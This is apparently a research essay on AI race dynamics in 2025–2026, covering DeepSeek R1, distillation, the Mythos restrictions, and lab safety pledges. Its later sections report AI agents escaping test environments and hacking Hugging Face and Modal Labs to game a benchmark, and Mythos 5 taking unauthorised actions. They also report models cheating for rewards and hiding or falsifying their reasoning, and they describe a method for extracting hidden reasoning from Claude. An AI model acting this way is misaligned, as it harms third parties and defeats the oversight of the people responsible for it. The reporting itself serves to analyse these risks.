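Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The figure includes R1-Zero but leaves out the base model, which DeepSeek said had cost about $5.6 million to train. It also excludes salaries, earlier research and the price of buying the chips, so the low figure applies to a company that already had nearly everything else it needed.

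The main reinforcement learning runs took less than 12 days in total on 512 chips, so DeepSeek could have decided to build R1 after seeing o1-preview and still have finished by January. It had published its learning algorithm in early 2024 and tried the method on a smaller model before scaling up. The method was a latent capability until DeepSeek applied it to a leading model. OpenAI's announcement probably made DeepSeek more confident that this would be worthwhile, though there is no good evidence of when the company started.

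DeepSeek also used R1 to improve six smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta, training them to imitate the 800,000 examples from the third step without further reinforcement learning. For a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly. The model trained on the examples scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, while one of the same size trained with reinforcement learning scored only 47 per cent.

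### How OpenAI responded

A week after R1 appeared, Sam Altman called it impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. But Altman had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and he repeated the plan three days before R1's release. The launch date is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek made OpenAI hurry.

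R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI was willing to share. DeepSeek let users read R1's full reasoning, and in early February OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. Altman gave R1 some of the credit for this change. He also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. In March OpenAI announced that it would release a model with open weights, which anyone could download, and the release followed in August.

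OpenAI already had a stronger model when R1 came out. It had presented o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, according to dates compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek had therefore matched OpenAI's best product but not its best model. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately, only as part of GPT-5, and in April he reversed that decision. He gave several reasons for the reversal, including that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought and that combining everything in it was harder than expected. There is no firm evidence that DeepSeek caused either change.

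### Rediscovery

The main ways a second developer can gain an AI capability are to rediscover it, train on the first model's outputs, steal the weights, or download published weights.

A developer can reproduce a capability more easily if it knows the capability is achievable. The American government, for example, took the atomic bomb seriously only after British physicists had calculated that one could work. OpenAI similarly showed its rivals that reasoning models could work when it released o1-preview. Alibaba released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and Google followed in December, both within 100 days of OpenAI's release. This speed suggests that some of OpenAI's rivals had begun similar work before the announcement.

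R1-Zero learned to reason from problems with checkable answers rather than from another model's worked solutions, which is good evidence that a company could rediscover the central idea. Within days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $30 training a small model to play a number game and saw a similar effect.

DeepSeek may still have had some indirect help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the web pages used to train the base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not include this text deliberately. The base model's training data ended in July 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI and its testers had seen o1's reasoning, so these pages are unlikely to have contained it.

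### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the same abilities. Companies often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1's solutions. A rival can also do it without permission by opening accounts with a developer, asking its model a very large number of questions and training on the replies.

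Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 13 million of these to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

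The number of exchanges then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba between May and July, and 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. DeepSeek had needed only 800,000 examples to teach its small models to reason. But not every exchange became training data, since some of the companies also used Claude to grade answers or help with research.

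The same disclosure explains how some companies recovered reasoning that Anthropic had tried to hide. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning so that it could continue from it later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into full text. Anthropic has since added further protections. Hiding a model's reasoning can slow determined copiers but has not reliably stopped them.

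On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations. They said Chinese developers had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). The six companies they named include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to MeriTalk.

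The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The commerce ministry said, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, apparently to suggest that Chinese companies had not had time to copy. That argument is weak if a company can redirect its questions to a new model within a day. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry said that China's progress came from self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not answer the claims about particular companies. The article adds that distillation is not obviously illegal, and that American developers face lawsuits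 over training on other people's work.

Anthropic's evidence of large-scale copying in 2026 is detailed, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind it. The company also competes with those it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China. Its evidence has little bearing on R1, which came out more than a year before the campaigns Anthropic describes. The agencies' date of late 2024 overlaps with R1's development, so DeepSeek may have distilled American models then, but distillation is not needed to explain how R1 learned to reason.

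American export controls do little to prevent distillation, because they cover chips and the transfer of software. A former senior export official told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". An API is the interface programs use to send questions to a model. A developer can prevent distillation by not offering the model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are not generally available.

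### Stolen and published weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would not need to train a copy and, with enough chips, could start using the model almost immediately. Pakistan, by contrast, still needed years to build an enrichment plant after Abdul Qadeer Khan brought home centrifuge designs. There is no well-documented public case of a developer stealing a leading closed model from a competitor, and the accusations against DeepSeek concern its use of model outputs. The nearest precedents are leaks, such as the one in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with selected researchers.

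Publishing the weights has the same effect with the developer's consent. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Other companies could run it the same day, and users without the hardware for the full model could run a smaller version. Open release mostly helps developers who are further behind, because the leaders already have something as good. It also gives the capability to people who don't develop models, and the developer cannot take it back.

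Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers recently used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study fixes for security flaws in Firefox. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### The lag in late 2026

Most measurements of replication lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

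The measured lag of open models depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the difference could plausibly be chance. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so Kimi K2.6 counts as having caught up, although the scores alone would put it at least five months behind. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

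Other estimates cover different abilities and periods:

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
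| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its range on two kinds of test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also asked models to break into a simulated company network, an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warned that open models might not match the large jump in ability that two closed models had made in April 2026.

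Whether R1 matched o1 depends on the test. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, R1 did not catch up with o1, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that no other open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones, so its estimate of the gap may be too low.

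Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves. The published figures measure the lag behind the best model that outsiders have been able to test, and the lag behind the best internal model must often be greater. But an open-weight developer may finish a model some time before releasing it, and closed developers may match one another sooner than open-weight developers match them. The measured lag is therefore only a rough guide to how long one leading company can stay ahead of another.

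A reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026 is four to seven months, probably towards the upper end for cyber ability. R1's lag was 130 days, or slightly more than four months, so followers do not seem to have become much faster since then. However, they have kept up with models that are far more capable and expensive than o1.

### How a short lag affects the race

A short lag makes being first less valuable. If a better model brings in an extra $500 million a month until rivals match it, a 12-month lead is worth $6 billion and a four-month lead is worth $2 billion. A developer that expects rivals to catch up quickly therefore has less reason to take risks to get ahead. It also has less reason to fear coming second, because it can probably catch up quickly too.

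But a delay also uses up more of a short lead. Two months of extra safety testing would take up a sixth of a 12-month lead and half of a four-month one. This puts pressure on developers to move quickly even when they want to use the lead for good rather than for profit. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the same safeguards. If the lag is only a few months, there is a strong case for giving defenders the model soon.

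How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how its rivals are catching up. If they rely on distillation, they cannot start until the model is available, so the developer can test it for longer without shortening its lead. If they are close to discovering the same thing themselves, the lead shrinks whether or not the developer releases anything. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI could not easily have known which was true of DeepSeek. A developer that does not know may assume, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did, that its rivals are close, and release early as a precaution.

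DeepSeek was probably responding to a capability OpenAI had already shown, so R1 is not a good example of pre-emptive racing. But it may have made such racing more likely. Before R1, many people in the American industry believed that Chinese developers were much further behind. Afterwards it was harder to dismiss the possibility that a competitor had an equally good model almost ready.

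## Claude Mythos in 2026: a model held back from general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Unlike with the first Claude in 2022, Anthropic told its rivals both what the model could do and roughly how it intended to use it.

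### What the model could do and who received it

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's developers do not yet know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of them within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly always without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

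Outsiders could check some of this, because the maintainers of all three programs had already repaired the flaws. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but anyone who sees the document later can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had already written it in April. A rival could therefore verify part of the model's ability without using it, while a state close to building a bomb can rarely prove its ability so easily.

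The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Google competes directly with Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so some of the people with access to Mythos were well placed to report on it to a competitor.

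Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because attackers could use the same skills. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in capabilities. It wanted better safeguards to block dangerous requests, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. But it said its eventual goal was to let customers use "Mythos-class models at scale", and that other developers would soon have similar abilities. Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary, to give defenders a head start.

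The delay was short. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed a second line of models, called Fable, to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. By 12 June, 66 days after the first announcement, customers were using Fable 5, while Mythos 5 remained restricted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access for security teams on 21 August.

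### When rivals had something comparable

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was out by 24 April, when Transformer covered it in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That was 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI must already have been building it. It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. If it was one of the two closed models in which the AI Security Institute saw a large jump that April, Anthropic's lead in this field lasted only a few weeks.

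OpenAI did restrict access to its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to the news site Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

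Google took longer. Its Gemini 4 Argon appeared on 30 September and equalled GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google first offered the model to selected users, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

| Model | Date | First access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
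| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September (terms announced) | Broad release planned, with the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Selected users |

Developers that publish their weights cannot restrict access in this way. DeepSeek released V4 in the same week as GPT-5.5 and said that it was three to six months behind the leading models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Mythos was announced roughly that long before, so open-weight developers had either just reached Mythos Preview's level or had yet to make the same unusually large jump. This gave defenders about half a year to prepare, which fits Anthropic's prediction that the capability would soon spread.

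Restricted first access had become fairly normal among the leading American developers by the autumn. OpenAI and Google may have copied Anthropic, or each may have restricted access because it found similar dangers in its own model. No published evidence shows that either released a model earlier because of Mythos. The clearest change of schedule was OpenAI's decision to release Astra more slowly.

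### The export-control order of 12 June

The American government then restricted the models itself. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the Mythos or Fable models.

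Late that evening, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune). It probably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

Outsiders found the decision hard to assess. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

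Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the government first eased the order on 26 June, when it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, and the company planned to restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

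OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the two cases as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that June had described government access to new models as voluntary. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted published rules instead of decisions about one company at a time (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

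Case-by-case decisions can affect a race between developers because an order against one company leaves its competitors free to win its customers, whereas a fixed waiting period would delay everyone about equally. Nineteen days was probably too short to matter much, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June how long the order would last.

The order also left the capability in place. Anthropic still had the weights, and the terms Mayer Brown describes would not have stopped its American staff from using the models. The government was worried about powerful AI, but the effect of its order was to return two released models to internal use for those 19 days.

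### An internal model can help build the next one

Unlike a finished nuclear weapon in storage, an internal AI model can do a good deal to help its owner build a better one. Much AI research consists of writing code for a change to the training method, testing the change on a small model, studying the results and trying again. A capable model can do part of the work at each step. It can also produce examples for training its successor, much as DeepSeek used R1's solutions to train smaller models.

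In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and tasks that run with little supervision. Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and said that it routinely trains experimental models only for its own use.

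Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the gain from Anthropic's report that it was producing about eight times as much code. The difficulty is that people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. If these tasks cannot go any faster, then:

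overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time on other work + share of time on coding ÷ coding speed-up)

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and now code eight times as fast. Their overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, they would work only twice as fast. A model that can also choose and interpret experiments would raise this twofold limit. Kwa's colleagues disagreed about the right assumptions.

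### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

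The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, the estimate depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

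METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the tests mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

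Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. The faster trend is clear only when the internal models are included, so a rival that relied on public releases could have missed it.

Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concludes that those models might already have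 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

METR had unusually good access, but it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR could not show readers how it had weighed them.

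The redactions probably slowed any rival that hoped to copy Anthropic's methods, but they left in the most alarming finding, that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. Competitors could not check most of the reasons for this conclusion. In Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, each country's inspectors saw the other's accounts for themselves.

### Google's different answer

In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in Google's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

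METR and Google studied different companies with different measures, so both findings may be right. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when other developers are included, which could mean that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny mentions two other possible explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

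Google's position became less clear a few weeks later. In an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for much of Gemini's recovery. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), whose title roughly means "Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", highlights the same explanation. AI assistance may have only recently begun to matter, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for help that did not register as faster progress in Google's index, and rivals could not tell which.

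They had also just seen how misleading a lack of releases can be. According to DeepTech, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI laboratory. Within weeks, Google released Argon, its first large proprietary model in more than seven months, which matched OpenAI's best. American scientists in 1942 had wrongly inferred a large German programme from German capability. SemiAnalysis made the opposite mistake and underestimated a developer that had released little recently.

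### Models that employees think unsafe to release

More than two dozen sources told Axios that by late November Anthropic and OpenAI again had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

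The employees had two main technical worries. The first was that more capable models have become better at cheating to earn rewards during reinforcement learning. The second was that researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to spot dangerous plans, but some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training stronger models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through narrower products, such as tools for science or mathematics. This would reduce the risk of criminals using a model more than the risk of a model escaping control during testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased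 models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Keeping models internal would also make AI competition more like nuclear latency. Customers and independent testers could no longer measure the leading systems, and rivals would have to judge them from leaks, published results and their own progress. Each company could still use its best model for research. In theory, this hidden progress can make a competitor hurry even when it is not behind.

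Some results have already revealed the existence of unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outside mathematicians can check proofs, so these results are stronger evidence than a rumour, but they do not show how good the models are at other work or how soon customers could use them.

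### Reassurance or provocation

A rival that hears about a withheld model learns that the capability is achievable, that a competitor has it, and that the competitor sees some reason not to sell it. The last point could reassure the rival, since in Fuhrmann's account of nuclear latency, rivals respond better when they believe a programme is restrained. Anthropic's restraint meant giving up sales of its best model for about two months.

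Anthropic held Mythos back from general release, but it was using such models internally to develop new ones, and it had said that it wanted to release them eventually. OpenAI had less reason to fear an imminent Mythos launch but good reason to fear that Anthropic was improving faster in private. Withholding a model also protects its developer's lead from distillation, in which competitors train their own models on its outputs.

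Similarly, an employee who warns that an internal model is too powerful to release also tells competitors that it is very powerful. Both companies have some interest in giving this impression because they have been courting investors. But Mills's sources were criticising their employers, so they are less likely to have exaggerated for commercial reasons.

A researcher named Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Marks was describing the industry in general, not a response to Mythos, and the two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI's behaviour in August is evidence against the idea that fear of rivals keeps developers going. It slowed Astra's release within days of Anthropic disclosing Model 2 and saying that it did not need to pause its own most capable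 models.

The contrast with 2022 suggests that openness about intentions helped. OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT in two weeks because of rumours about Claude, with no word on Anthropic's plans. When Anthropic publicly announced Mythos and explained who would get it and why, no documented rush to release followed. There is much less evidence about training, where an internal model gives its owner the greatest advantage. OpenAI could delay selling Astra and still use it to build its successor.

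## Promises to slow down if rivals do, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the protections it plans to have when a model reaches them. All three have also stated in writing what they might do if a competitor went ahead without similar protections. In the summer of 2026, employees of these companies asked the American government to help make a collective slowdown possible, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. Most of these promises depend on what a developer believes its rivals already have or will have soon.

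### Competitor clauses

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

In the early versions Anthropic undertook to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, once a model had crossed a danger threshold, the company would pause training on anything equally capable until it had the required security. A footnote gave it a way out if a rival was careless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote exceptions of their own in 2025:

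| Framework | What a rival would have to do | What the developer might then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
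| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, if it says so publicly, adds little to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |

OpenAI promised to confirm that a rival had built such a system before changing anything, but Anthropic's clause also covered a rival that was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so a latent capability would have been enough. A mistaken estimate like the one American scientists made about Germany in 1942 could therefore have led Anthropic to lower its safeguards.

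On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Anthropic changed its policy because of what rivals might do, which is also the reasoning behind pre-emptive racing, but it did not lower any existing protection.

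The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that helps double the pace of AI progress. That autumn, METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, which suggests that the promises could now apply.

- **If Anthropic is ahead:** when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
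- **If every competitor is careful:** when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument themselves, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

In the most likely situation, a rival is close behind and Anthropic either cannot judge the rival's safeguards or thinks they are weak. Neither promise commits Anthropic to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in circumstances the promises do not cover. The first promise is especially hard to trigger because companies keep some models internal, so a developer can rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. For example, SemiAnalysis had ruled out Google as a leading developer only weeks before Gemini 4 Argon appeared.

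Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change because they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs. They came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. The old thresholds also gave the company a reason not to admit reaching one, since the admission could have forced it to stop. Mowshowitz was less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing Anthropic as basically giving up on hard commitments.

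Both views are reasonable, but the change clearly gives rivals much less reassurance that they can slow down without Anthropic racing past them. Anthropic's promise to stop no longer applies regardless of what others do, and instead depends on its private reading of the competition.

### Asking for a brake

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published a post calling for a way to slow or temporarily pause leading AI development worldwide. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the institute, argued in the post that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, and that society and safety research would need time to catch up. Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with an accelerator and no brake.

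Clark and Favaro wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They did not propose that Anthropic stop alone, because they thought this would only change who was in the lead. Their main worry, quoted in Quartz, was that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Argentine and Brazilian inspectors could check each other's uranium by weighing it, but a training run involves no comparable material.

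The idea gained support after a security failure. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing work on capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

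A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies within hours. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

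The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that many of them wanted the option of slowing rather than an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were asking for a kind of latent capability, in this case the ability to slow down. That made the statement easy to sign, even for executives whose companies were spending heavily on their next models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would accept a real slowdown.

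### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman discussed the pause publicly in late July, and the company gave details in mid-August. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The company was adding monitoring and tighter test environments, partly because it had rated the unreleased Astra model a "critical" cybersecurity risk. It had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It seems to have at least partly kept this promise, which did not depend on what its rivals did.

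Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It was responding to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

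There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic sped up on learning that the other had paused, as each should have if fear of losing ground always makes developers race. Anthropic could have known about OpenAI's pause by the end of July, and it soon paused some training too. Google had announced no pause by then, and it released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But a model of that size takes months to prepare, so Google had almost certainly begun it before Anthropic disclosed anything.

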